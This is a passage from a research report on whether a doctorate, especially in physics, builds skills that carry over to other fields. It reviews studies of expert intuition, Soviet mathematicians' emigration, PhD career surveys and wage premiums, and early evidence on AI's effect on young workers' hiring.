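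A written test after two years also measures only part of rigour. Knowing general rules about samples or control groups would not have helped anyone find the misapplied formula that Matthew Schwartz caught in Claude's calculation.

### Why intuition stays close to home

Intuition seems to carry over to a new field much less well than rules of evidence do. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to separate problems about springs from problems about sloping surfaces. The doctoral students grouped the problems by physical principle, so a spring problem and a slope problem could go together if conservation of energy solved both. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili explain in *Creativity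 at the Knowledge Frontier* that this helps because recognising the principle brings to mind everything an expert knows about using it.

The doctoral students' advantage was their knowledge of mechanics. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they could sort problems in biochemistry or contract law any better than the undergraduates, because they would not have known the principles to sort by. They might have been more inclined to look for principles, which could help them learn a new subject, but the experiment did not test this.

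Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master recognises between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and that learning them takes about a decade of serious play. These patterns would be almost useless in another game.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had long admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people should trust intuitive judgement only when the situation is regular enough to predict and the person judging has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. How confident that person feels is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers now broadly agree that intuitive expertise develops only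 under specifiable conditions.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. Those Klein and his colleagues studied had more than ten years' experience of how fires spread and could see the results of their decisions within minutes. At a burning building, they usually thought of only one option, ran through it in their heads and acted on it if it seemed to work. The researchers had expected them to compare two. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each one, but his forecasts turned out to be almost worthless.

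A newcomer to a field does not meet the second condition, even if the field is regular, because she has not had time to learn its patterns. Patterns from her old field can also mislead her. Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could often spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, using signs they found hard to put into words. Researchers identified these signs and found that a few were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults. An excellent nurse from an adult ward could therefore have made the wrong call by trusting her instincts with newborns.

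Even good general training does not make intuition reliable. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments needed. The methodologists knew the relevant rules but chose badly when they followed their intuition. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that researchers calculate the sample size instead. Similarly, a physicist who enters a new field can use the formal checks she already knows until she learns which of her hunches still hold.

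Kahneman and Klein's conditions also bear on how useful intuition will remain within a field. A physicist choosing a numerical method finds out within hours whether it works, so she can develop a good feel for it. She might see only ten or twenty research directions through to the end in her career, which gives her far less chance to learn which ones succeed. But a regular setting with plenty of quick feedback is also where a machine can learn most easily, so the intuitions that people can trust most may be among the easier ones to automate. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. A simple formula that imitated each clinician's own judgements was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician, mainly because it was consistent.

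### Does a doctorate make people learn faster?

People with doctorates often say the degree taught them how to learn. To find out whether it did, or whether fast learners are simply more likely to do doctorates, researchers would have to measure how fast the same people learn something unfamiliar before and after the doctorate, then compare the change with that of equally able people who took jobs instead.

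Lehman and colleagues came closest, because they tested the same students twice. Verbal reasoning scores, a crude measure of general ability, rose a little among students in every subject. But verbal reasoning also improves in young adults who do any mentally demanding work, and the study had no comparison group outside graduate school. The psychology students' gains in statistics are more convincing because students in other subjects did not make them. Those gains involved particular rules, though, and are no reason to think that psychology students would learn Japanese or accountancy any faster.

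Experience can even slow people down when the best method changes. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins in which people measured out water using three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jug, then using it to fill the middle-sized jug once and the smallest twice. After several problems solved this way, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works, but it is much simpler to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. Nobody who had done the full set of practice problems found the simpler method, but over 60 per cent of a group that Luchins had warned to be careful did.

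How fast people learn a new topic also depends on what they already know. A physicist picks up a new simulation method more quickly than a historian does, mainly because she already knows the mathematics and the programming. She would lose some of that speed in a field where this knowledge was irrelevant, even though it looks like a general talent from outside. On the evidence so far, doctoral graduates are probably quick learners on average, but nobody has shown how much of their speed comes from the training.

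### Mathematicians who had to find a new field

Tests and puzzles show little about what happens to a career when a speciality loses its value. The collapse of the Soviet Union created a natural experiment, because it changed people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their own choices. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated after 1992, and around a third of them settled in the United States. Those who settled there increased the number of mathematicians in the country by only 1.1 per cent, but their earlier output equalled 3.4 per cent of the Americans'. They were concentrated in a few fields, such as partial differential equations, which accounted for 10.4 per cent of Soviet papers and 3.3 per cent of American ones.

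In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) sorted mathematics into ten "Soviet-style" fields, where Soviet mathematicians had published most, and 63 others. They used American Mathematical Society records to follow Americans who already worked in the Soviet-style fields. In their model, a mathematician changes field only if she would lose more by staying than by moving. Suppose her work is worth 10 in her own field and 8 in the best alternative, and she would lose another 1 by switching. She will stay until new competitors push the value of her work in her own field below 7.

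Many American mathematicians did change fields after the influx of Soviet mathematicians. Before it, Americans whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field had a 30 to 35 per cent chance of writing any later paper outside those fields. By 2005 the chance had risen to about 50 per cent. Americans who had started in other fields did not move towards the Soviet-style ones. After Borjas and Doran allowed for differences between individuals, the influx was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of leaving. Mathematicians in other countries also moved away from these fields, though less strongly, so part of the shift was probably a change of fashion. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the newcomers account for about 7.5 points.

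The mathematicians who moved were mostly younger and less productive. Having tenure, a permanent academic post, reduced the chance of entering a new field by 3.5 percentage points. Mathematicians who published around 3.5 papers a year, roughly the top 1 per cent, were no more likely to enter a new field than before. The best mathematicians would have found moving easier than most, so Borjas and Doran suspect they stayed because they gained ideas from the Soviet arrivals.

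Mathematicians took longer to publish when they moved to a new field. Those who kept working in Soviet-style fields published a paper about every 0.8 years. A first paper in another field came 2.3 years after the mathematician's previous paper before 1992, and 5.1 years after it from then on. Some of that difference arises because people who rarely publish have long gaps whether or not they move. When Borjas and Doran compared each mathematician with his or her own usual pace, a first move out of the Soviet-style fields lengthened the gap by about 0.8 years before 1992 and about 2.1 years afterwards. The added delay was much shorter for prolific mathematicians.

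These figures do not prove that retraining caused the delay. Some mathematicians may have changed field because they were already struggling to publish. The records also leave out anyone who tried to change field and never published again, so they understate the harm to the least successful.

Even with those reservations, the movers' success is good evidence that some broad mathematical skill carries over between fields. By Borjas and Doran's citation-based measure, most pairs of fields were almost as far apart as possible, and only about 2 per cent were at all close. Yet people with a doctorate in one field learned to prove publishable theorems in another, typically within a few years. They remained within mathematics, however, where every field has the same standard of proof.

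New doctoral students could avoid these costs by choosing another field from the start. The share of American mathematicians' first papers in Soviet-style fields fell from about 33 per cent in 1989 to about 22 per cent in 2007. Students today face a harder choice because arriving Soviet mathematicians crowded ten fields and left 63 others open, whereas an AI model that proves theorems in one field can usually do so in many.

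### When broad knowledge helped and when it hurt

Teodoridis and colleagues used the same event to study whether generalists or specialists adapt better when a field speeds up. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in secret, so the collapse of the regime released decades of results at once. Some areas of pure mathematics gained a great deal of new material, while others hardly changed.

The study sampled mathematicians outside the Soviet Union who had published at least four papers in pure mathematics in the 1980s. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields. Generalists were the most diverse tenth, with a cut-off of 0.29 on a diversity index. Someone with a single subfield scores 0 on this index, and someone who splits ten papers equally between two scores about 0.29, so a "generalist" might have worked in just two or three areas of pure mathematics. The full sample contained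 6,358 people. The researchers also compared 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the Soviet Union collapsed, and found similar results.

In areas that changed little, specialists' yearly output fell by about 22 per cent relative to that of generalists. Output counts each paper once, plus once for every citation it later received. In fast-moving areas, specialists gained 83 per cent on generalists compared with that baseline. Combined with the 22 per cent drop, this means their output rose by about 43 per cent relative to generalists in the same areas. Generalists in fast-moving areas did 37 per cent worse than those in slow ones.

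Teodoridis and colleagues attribute this to how people find new ideas. In a slow field, specialists gradually run out of new ways to combine familiar results, while generalists can borrow ideas from other fields. In a fast field, new results arrive that only someone with deep knowledge can absorb quickly. Other mathematicians seem to have taken this into account when choosing collaborators. Relative to their counterparts in slow areas, specialists in fast-moving areas saw their number of collaborators rise by 18 per cent, while generalists saw theirs fall by 31 per cent.

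Specialists prospered in fields that many Americans were leaving. This finding and Borjas and Doran's could both be true if an influx makes a field harder for most people in it and hardest for those with shallow knowledge of it. Borjas and Doran describe the average American, who faced new competitors for jobs and space in journals. Teodoridis and colleagues compare specialists with generalists and include mathematicians in other countries. Their result also held in Japan, where no Soviet mathematicians are known to have settled, so it seems to come from the new ideas.

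The study gives graduates reason to doubt that faster change always favours broad training. It supports the view that people learn fastest close to what they already know. However, its generalists were people with broad knowledge, and it did not measure their rigour or how well they learned outside mathematics. Teodoridis and colleagues also exclude scientific revolutions from their conclusion. When a field's foundations change, as they did when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, specialists may hold on to methods that no longer work.

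AI might fill a field with new results that people must interpret, in which case the mathematics evidence suggests that specialists will cope best. It might instead make the specialist's methods pointless. Her position would then be closer to that of Luchins's practised subjects, who kept using a laborious method when an easier one was available. AI also differs from the Soviet papers because it can read results and work out what follows from them.

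### Specialised skills that rest on general ones

The choice between general and specialised training may be partly false if people need one to use the other. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, looked for such dependencies in American surveys that rate the level of 120 skills required in nearly a thousand occupations. They classed 31 skills as general (such as oral expression), 43 as intermediate and 46 as specific (such as programming).

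Hosseinioun and colleagues inferred which skills depend on which from how often occupations require both. Suppose that, out of 100 occupations, 60 require mathematics, 15 require programming and 14 require both. Then 93 per cent of the occupations that require programming also require mathematics, while only 23 per cent of those that require mathematics also require programming. Hosseinioun and colleagues would conclude that programming depends on mathematics. They call such specialised skills "nested". Repairing, by contrast, is specialised but mostly appears alongside other specialised skills.

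Occupations that require more nested skill pay more, but most of the difference disappears among occupations with similar general requirements. An earlier draft, *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2023), reported that the premium almost vanished. Repairing and similar skills seemed to lower pay, but only because the jobs that use them need little general skill. Among jobs with equal general requirements, these skills raised pay.

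Hosseinioun and colleagues also examined 70 million job changes in more than 20 million CVs. As people advance, they move into jobs that require more of both general and nested skills, and these requirements level off within about five jobs. For example, a registered nurse who becomes a nurse practitioner needs more knowledge of medicine and biology as well as stronger general skills. This suggests that general skills keep developing alongside specialised ones well after people leave education.

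The data describe occupations rather than individual workers' abilities, so they cannot show that general skills account for higher pay and specialised ones add little. If nearly every well-paid job requires both, their effects on pay will be hard to separate statistically. The researchers also inferred which skills depend on which from how common each skill is. Mathematics could therefore appear to come before programming simply because more jobs ask for it, although the researchers filtered out pairs that occurred together only by chance.

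The study also measures what jobs require, so it cannot show that specialising improves a person's general skills, or that she could take those skills to an unrelated job. It does suggest that employers may not value broad training much on its own, because the jobs that pay well for general skills usually require specialised skills too. A physicist who changes field therefore keeps her general skills but has to build new specialised ones before she can earn what she used to.

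Hosseinioun and colleagues found that nested skills score lower on an index of automation risk. That result looks doubtful now, because programming is one of their main examples and is among the tasks that AI agents do best.

### How far, and at what price

A physicist who joined a company that runs clinical trials would find some of her skills useful sooner than others. If her research involved noisy data, she could apply what she knows about samples and control groups almost immediately. Her instinct for which results look wrong would be much less reliable, because she would not yet know how often patients stop taking their tablets or which side effects are common. Developing that instinct might take several years of cases, with quick and honest feedback on her guesses. Until then, she would have to rely on calculation and on colleagues who know medicine.

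People tend to lose more when they move to a more distant field. Schwartz and others like him can probably move between areas of particle physics fairly easily, since they keep most of their knowledge. In Gathmann and Schönberg's German data, graduates who lost their jobs and moved to a distant occupation lost more than twice as much pay as those who found similar work. Mathematicians who changed fields went an extra year or two without a paper, though they had good reasons to choose their moves carefully.

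The value of broad skills depends even more on how often people have to change fields. Suppose each change costs the equivalent of one year's income. One change in a 30-year career costs about 3 per cent of lifetime earnings, which good broad skills would easily justify. If AI keeps taking over new specialities and a physicist has to move every five years, she loses about 20 per cent. She would also never stay in one field long enough to rebuild expert intuition.

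## Which skills do physicists and other PhDs use, and which are they paid for?

Physicists who leave the university usually change field as well, so their careers are a rough test of what a doctorate is worth elsewhere. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) has surveyed new physics graduates for more than 40 years, and in 2011 it also surveyed physicists who had finished their doctorates 10 to 15 years earlier. The surveys cover the jobs physicists took and the skills they used. The best evidence on how much a doctorate adds to pay covers all subjects and comes mostly from Canada and Europe.

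### First jobs

US universities awarded an average of 1,900 physics doctorates a year in 2021 and 2022 (Fitzgerald, *Careers by the numbers*, 2024). About one graduate in seven left the country. The rest split roughly evenly between postdocs (temporary research posts) and jobs with no set end date, which the American Institute of Physics calls "potentially permanent".

Among postdocs, 63 per cent worked in the same subfield as their dissertation, and only 16 per cent worked outside physics. Among graduates with potentially permanent jobs, 63 per cent worked outside physics, even though AIP counted anyone who named physics as a secondary field as working in physics. Of this group, 21 per cent worked in software, 14 per cent in data science and 11 per cent in engineering. Nearly three-quarters worked in the private sector, and about 15 per cent had academic jobs.

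Computing's share of jobs has been growing for some years. A careers talk by the American Physical Society (APS, 2024) reports 17 per cent in computer software or hardware, 13 per cent in data science and 15 per cent in engineering for the classes of 2016 to 2020. Computing and data science together rose from 30 to 35 per cent of potentially permanent jobs, though the categories do not match exactly.

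Physics graduates who finished in the 2023–24 academic year started work as AI tools were spreading. About 40 per cent of new PhDs who entered the workforce used the tools routinely at work, most often to write, debug or optimise code, according to Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work for coding, repetitive tasks* (2025). The figure for new bachelor's graduates was about 23 per cent. Almost one in five of the PhDs worked in AI development, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025). One was building camera systems that detect objects for self-driving cars, and a postdoc was building AI models to estimate the distances to galaxies. Their physics training had helped them enter this field.

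### What new PhDs use at work

AIP asked physicists from the classes of 2015 and 2016 how often they used particular skills (Mulvey 2020, *Physics Doctorates*). Among those with potentially permanent jobs outside universities, the three technical skills used most often were problem solving, programming, and design and development. Those still working in physics used a wider range of technical skills than those in engineering, and a much wider range than those in software. The software group was also the least likely to use physics, including its basic principles.

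Among interpersonal and management skills, teamwork ranked first for use and technical writing second. Project management ranked ahead of writing for daily or weekly use alone. Doctoral programmes rarely teach these skills as subjects, and students pick them up during their degrees.

Problem solving's first place is weak evidence that broad skills carried over, because almost every skilled job involves it and the label could cover anything from rigour to knowing which piece of laboratory software has a bug. Programming is a more informative answer. A physicist who learns to code for her thesis can use that skill in a bank, a hospital or a software company. Programming is useful in far more tasks than one simulation method, but is still technical work that a machine can do. About a quarter of the group with potentially permanent jobs had gone into software, where they used little physics.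 Part of the apparent reward for general training was probably a reward for programming skills they had learned on the side.

Physicists in software were more likely than those in physics or engineering to call themselves underemployed, meaning they thought the job was beneath their qualifications. They were also the most satisfied with their jobs overall, perhaps partly because of pay. Mulvey (2019), in an earlier instalment of *Physics Doctorates*, reports that private-sector jobs paid these graduating classes a median starting salary of $105,000, with a very wide range.

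AIP had some information on 44 per cent of the 3,679 people in these two classes, but for about a third of that 44 per cent it came from their supervisors, who could not describe the skills the graduates used at work. The skills data therefore come from roughly 1,050 people, fewer than three in ten, and exclude graduates who left the country. Satisfied people may also have been more willing to reply.

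### Ten to fifteen years later

The 2011 follow-up included 503 physicists in the American private sector. AIP's *Careers Outside of Academia are Richly Rewarding for PhD Physicists* (2015) reports that 85 per cent of them worked in STEM fields, though not necessarily in physics. More than three-quarters earned over $100,000 a year. Seventy-one per cent described their jobs as intellectually challenging, and 61 per cent thought their work was appropriate for someone with their degree.

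These physicists had mostly stayed close to their technical training. Those in industry said they often relied on both general scientific knowledge and their specific training in physics. Those who had later taken law or business degrees used less of their specialised physics, but still used its mathematics and its approach to problems. They had moved furthest from their training and had needed a second qualification to do so, which fits Hosseinioun and colleagues' finding that well-paid jobs tend to require specialised skills as well as general ones.

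Physicists who move into finance change subject completely but often do similar tasks, so finance is weaker evidence for broad skills than it first appears. Nearly 80 per cent of the physicists in finance thought their job suited someone with their degree, well above the private-sector average. Their work often consisted of complex mathematical modelling and simulation, and AIP was surprised to find that they often worked alongside other physicists. A Monte Carlo simulation of electrons in a crystal is built much like one that values an option by following thousands of imaginary share prices. By Gathmann and Schönberg's measure, which compares occupations by their tasks, the move from physics to a bank's modelling team would probably count as a short one.

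Most physicists stayed in the sector where they took their first job after any postdoc. AIP's *Physics PhDs Ten Years Later* (2018), which draws on the same follow-up, found that 90 per cent of those who started in industry were still in that sector 10 to 15 years after the doctorate, compared with 91 per cent for academia and 71 per cent for government. "Industry" covers the whole private sector, so someone who left a chip maker for a hedge fund counts as having stayed. The figures therefore show that people rarely moved from industry back to universities, but not how often they changed field within the private sector.

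Another report on the follow-up, *Physics PhDs Ten Years Later* (Porter, 2019), looked at what the physicists thought had helped them. Porter sorted answers from 1,407 people into 47 themes. Hard work came up most often, followed by problem-solving skills, interpersonal skills and persistence. People in the private sector credited their skills and mentioned the ability to learn new things more often than academics did. One wrote of learning during the PhD that "I am capable of learning pretty much anything". Another attributed their success to being "a generalist instead of a specialist".

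Private-sector physicists also gave more credit than others to their background in physics, mathematics or engineering. One said that this background had been critical for "getting me in the door" and had made an engineering job possible with little extra learning. They often said that a lack of interpersonal or business skills had held them back, and some complained that employers were biased against hiring PhDs. These accounts come from people who succeeded, and someone who worked just as hard and learned just as fast but failed to find a good job might have explained their career differently.

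The follow-up has serious sampling limits. American universities awarded 5,194 physics doctorates in the four classes it covered (1996, 1997, 2000 and 2001). AIP found contact details for about 3,400 of the graduates, and 1,544 replied. AIP says the respondents are not representative because people in industry were harder to reach, which left academics over-represented. Sigma Pi Sigma (2017), the physics honour society, reports that 45 per cent of physicists worked in the private sector and 43 per cent in academic jobs 10 to 14 years after the doctorate. If those figures come from the same survey, as seems likely, the true private-sector share was higher. The physicists AIP could not find may also have had worse careers than those it found.

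### Skills across the sciences

Sinche, Layton and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based evaluation of transferrable skills and job satisfaction for science PhDs*, surveyed 8,099 people who had earned doctorates in the natural sciences, computing, engineering or social sciences between 2004 and 2014. Respondents rated 15 skills from 1 to 5 on how far they had developed each one during the doctorate and how important it was to success in their current job. About 3,800 of them held jobs other than postdocs. The table gives average ratings for eight of the skills.

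| Skill | Developed during the doctorate | Importance in current job |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the discipline | 4.73 | 4.16 |
| Analysing data | 4.66 | 4.32 |
| Making decisions and solving problems | 4.37 | 4.59 |
| Learning quickly | 4.18 | 4.44 |
| Creative thinking | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| Time management | 3.87 | 4.60 |
| Teamwork | 3.66 | 4.43 |
| Managing others | 3.26 | 3.99 |

Of 15 skills, knowledge of the discipline was rated highest for training but ranked only thirteenth for importance at work. Learning quickly ranked sixth for importance, and people rated its importance slightly above the level they felt they had reached. Sinche and colleagues found that learning quickly, time management and managing a project mattered more in careers that did not centre on research, which accounted for 47 per cent of the jobs. People in those careers were just as satisfied as researchers.

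The result supports the idea that most PhDs mainly use broad skills at work, though less strongly than it seems to. Knowledge of the discipline was still rated 4.16 out of 5, which makes it very important in most of these jobs. The two questions also used different scales, one for agreement that a skill had developed and the other for its importance, so the gaps between the columns are only a rough guide. Sinche and colleagues recruited by email and social media, and 61 per cent of the sample were life scientists. Most importantly, people were rating themselves, and a quick learner could easily credit the doctorate with a talent she already had.

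A skill's rated importance is also a poor guide to how well it pays. Time management ranked highest, but employers can find it in people with no degree. Salary records are needed to determine which parts of a doctorate employers pay for.

### When a doctorate pays

*The Opportunity Cost of a PhD* (Benjamin, Miloucheva and Vigezzi, 2025) links enrolment records to tax files for everyone who finished a bachelor's degree at a Canadian public university in 2009. It also uses censuses from 1991 to 2021 to compare people at every stage of working life.

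In 2019, ten years after their first degree, men with PhDs earned over a fifth less than men who had stopped at a bachelor's degree. The gap for women was small and could have been due to chance. People with a first degree in the physical sciences earned around 11 per cent less if they had gone on to a PhD. Economics and business was the only area where people with PhDs already earned more. But the PhDs had been working for five years at most, and many were probably still in postdocs.

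The pay of PhDs relative to other graduates rises with age. In the 2016 census, men with PhDs who worked full time overtook bachelor's graduates at about 35 but did not overtake master's graduates until about 55. Women with PhDs earned roughly the same as women with master's degrees at first and were the best-paid group from about 40.

University professors account for nearly all of the earnings advantage of a PhD over a master's degree. Men with PhDs who worked outside universities earned almost the same as men with master's degrees throughout most of their careers, and women outside universities earned only modestly more. From 1991 to 2021, full-time workers with PhDs earned about 30 per cent more than those with bachelor's degrees. Excluding professors, the premium was about 20 per cent.

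The median Canadian PhD takes six years, so a 45-year-old with a doctorate has about six years less work experience than a 45-year-old with a master's degree. If they earn the same, employers value the doctorate about as much as the experience it replaced. But equal pay does not make up for the earnings the PhD graduate gave up as a student, while living on about 22,000 Canadian dollars a year.

Professors also gain by retiring later. Suppose a man with a master's degree earns 70,000 dollars a year for six years while a doctoral student earns 22,000. The student gives up 288,000 dollars. If he becomes a professor and earns 15,000 dollars a year more than the other man between 55 and 65, he recovers 150,000. If he then works until 70 at 130,000 dollars a year while the other man retires, he earns another 650,000. In this example, most of the payoff comes from five extra years of work, which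 some people would consider a drawback.

The late payoff may shrink for people who are students now. A 60-year-old professor in the 2016 census started out when university posts were easier to get. Benjamin and colleagues found that the average premium hardly changed over 30 years but fell for recent graduates and rose for older ones. They attribute the decline mainly to fewer recent graduates becoming professors. Among men with PhDs, very low and very high earnings both became more common.

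### Managers in Britain

Marini and Henseke used the UK Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2019 to compare people with PhDs and people whose highest degree was a master's. They report in their summary that PhD holders earned about £1.60 to £3.10 an hour more, mostly because they succeeded in getting managerial positions. A PhD holder in a managerial role could earn almost £5 an hour more than a peer without managerial responsibilities. PhD holders who became highly specialised and did not lead anyone earned almost no more than people with a master's.

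Times Higher Education's *Will a PhD make you better off?* (2023) reports slightly different figures from the journal article. PhD holders earned £26 an hour on average, against £23 for master's graduates, and PhDs who became managers earned a premium of £6. A doctorate cost about £90,000 in fees and lost income, even with a scholarship of £18,000 a year. PhD holders took 33 years on average to catch up with master's graduates, or 20 years if their degree was in a STEM subject. A constant premium of £3 an hour over 1,800 hours a year would recover the cost in about 17 years, so the 33-year average presumably reflects a premium that starts small and grows as people are promoted.

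PhD holders' higher chance of becoming managers is unlikely to fully explain why they earn more than master's graduates. If specialists earned the same with either degree and all managers earned £5 an hour more, a PhD premium of £1.60 an hour would require PhD holders to be 32 percentage points more likely to be managers, which is a very large difference. PhD holders probably also earn more than master's graduates when both are managers.

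In the British results, PhDs in academia earned 20 per cent less than PhDs in other sectors, whereas in the Canadian results professors were the ones who did well. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since the Canadian group consists of professors and the British one probably includes junior researchers on short contracts. But if the same training earns a premium in one country's universities and a penalty in the other's, part of the return must come from how each country pays for particular posts.

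### Other European evidence

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) used British tax records to compare people at age 35 who had the same background and prior attainment. Women with PhDs earned 8 per cent more than similar women without a postgraduate degree, while men with PhDs earned 9 per cent less than similar men. Very few PhD holders of either sex were unemployed or on low pay, so the degree seems to have given them some protection against both. According to a summary of the study on FE News, an education news site, the returns for men were negative in most subjects, with some evidence that they kept growing after 35. Canadian men with PhDs were only just catching up with bachelor's graduates at about 35, so the British men's loss may be temporary.

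Carnicelli and Suhonen, in *Returns to doctoral education in Finland*, used national registers and surveys to study the job market for PhDs. Finnish employers competed hard for PhDs until the late 2000s. In the 2010s, unemployment among PhDs rose, more of them worked in jobs that did not need the degree, and their wage premium stagnated. The premium was much higher for women than for men, as in Canada and Britain. Companies with a higher share of PhDs had higher wages and productivity, but a company's productivity and profits did not change significantly around the time it hired its first PhD. Productive companies may hire more PhDs, or one new employee may make too small a difference to detect.

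Studies in Denmark and the Netherlands found no wage premium for a PhD over a master's degree after allowing for personal characteristics and sector, according to a review in Ballarino and Cantalini's *The PhD Premium* (2025). French graduates who went into the private sector in the 2010s found permanent jobs faster than those who stayed in academia but were more likely to feel that their skills were going to waste.

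### Does the post earn the premium, or the person?

These results may mean that broad skills earn a return only in certain jobs. A professor uses judgement to choose research questions, and a manager uses it to decide which projects to back and which results to act on. A specialist with no team mostly carries out work that someone else has chosen, like the physicist who simulates materials for her manager. On this reading, the doctorate teaches or strengthens judgement, and the market pays for it once a person holds a job that uses it.

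In Sinche and colleagues' ratings, managing others ranked second-lowest of 15 skills for development during the doctorate. So if PhDs earn their premium by managing, they earn it partly with a skill their training hardly covered. But they might be promoted for something else the doctorate gave them, such as an understanding of the technical work they oversee, which would be a reward for depth.

Comparing pay only among people who are not managers also creates a bias. If the doctorate helps its most capable holders into management, the PhDs who remain specialists are a weaker group than the specialists with master's degrees, and the comparison understates how much the doctorate raised their pay. Others stay specialists because they like research and will accept less money to do it, which Marini and Henseke describe as "a taste for science". The near-zero premium for specialists with PhDs therefore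 does not prove that employers put no value on their extra skill.

Differences in pay may also reflect who enters a PhD rather than what the training adds. Canada's enrolment records allow an unusually direct check because they include people who were admitted to a PhD and then left. Benjamin and colleagues followed everyone who started a PhD between 2010 and 2012 and compared their pay nine years later. Men who graduated earned about 12 per cent less than men who left in the first year. In the physical sciences, graduates of both sexes earned nearly a fifth less than first-year leavers. For women overall, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

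At Canada's five leading research universities, PhD graduates earned about 15 per cent less than people who left in their first year. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these universities may be very good at picking able people, whom employers then reward whether or not they finish. Graduates of top universities may also be more likely to take postdocs, which hold down their pay for longer.

Among men, those who left a PhD without the degree after four or more years earned nearly a fifth less than those who left in the first year. This comparison doesn't support the idea that several years of research, without the degree, build broad skills that employers pay for. However, late leavers may have been struggling for reasons that also hurt them at work, and the first-year leavers include people who quit because they had a good offer. Nine years is also too soon to show any gain that arrives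 at 55.

If employers use the PhD mainly to identify able people, it should lose value as more people earn one. Ballarino and Cantalini tested this across 20 European countries with labour force data for 2009 to 2020. In countries with more PhDs, the degree did less for a person's chance of becoming a professor but more for the chance of a good job outside academia. The benefit outside academia came from spending on research and development, which tends to be higher where there are more PhDs. The income premium was not significantly related to the number of PhDs. Twenty countries are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that demand for research affects the value of a PhD at least as much as the degree's scarcity does.

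Selection explains the results for men outside universities fairly well. These men earn about as much as master's graduates, and the remaining gap with bachelor's graduates could come from ability or skills they had before the doctorate. Selection explains the results for women less well, because British women's gain remained when they were compared with women of the same background and attainment. Benjamin and colleagues note that women give up less income by studying because their alternatives pay less. Women with PhDs were also much more likely than other women to work full time from their mid-forties onwards, which raises lifetime earnings whatever the hourly rate.

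None of these pay studies covers physicists separately. AIP reports high salaries for mid-career physicists but has no comparison group, so its data cannot show how much the same people would have earned with a master's degree in engineering.

### Careers that began before capable AI

All of these careers took shape before AI could do much technical work. The physicists in the 2011 follow-up finished their doctorates between 1996 and 2001, and the British pay data stop in 2019. Even the class of 2024 answered AIP's questions about a year before Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude's work on a particle physics paper.

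The most common routes out of physics now look the most exposed to AI. More than a third of new PhDs with potentially permanent jobs went into software or data science, where programming is a central task and AI agents are strong. Finance paid physicists more for modelling they already knew how to do. If AI can do that modelling in both laboratories and banks, a physicist gains much less by moving from one to the other. Professors and managers depend less on doing the technical work themselves, but the Canadian record shows that recent graduates' premium can fall without any new technology, because there are fewer posts.

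AIP found that people rarely change sector, which suggests that the first job matters for a long time. The classes of 2000 and 2001 graduated around an economic downturn, yet AIP found no difference between the sectors where they ended up and those of the classes of 1996 and 1997. After a recession, though, employers return to hiring for much the same work. A graduate whose usual first job has been automated may have to start in a different sector and, if past patterns hold, would probably stay there.

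## What has happened to the hiring and pay of highly trained workers since AI spread?

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into jobs where AI can do much of the work, while base salaries have barely changed. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI has caused. They also know little about people with doctorates, because the latest figures come from payroll records that they sort by age and occupation, not by degree.

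### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could take on.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

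The same records show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across all ages, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs than before, but did not dismiss those already in them more often.

Employment also depended on how people used AI in an occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which separate requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. In occupations where such automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Where people mostly asked for help, young workers' employment did not suffer and that of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

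ADP's data may exaggerate the pattern, because its clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only about 2 percentage points in 2024, and could have been zero. In the ADP data it was about 13 points for the same period.

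### Interest rates, remote work and education

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs make firms hire less. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the case for blaming AI was flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit them with suggesting a test that compares occupations equally sensitive to interest rates. Among young workers, the estimated gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 17.8 percentage points with this adjustment and 17.9 without it. The jobs that suffer most from high rates are often ones that AI hardly affects, such as construction.

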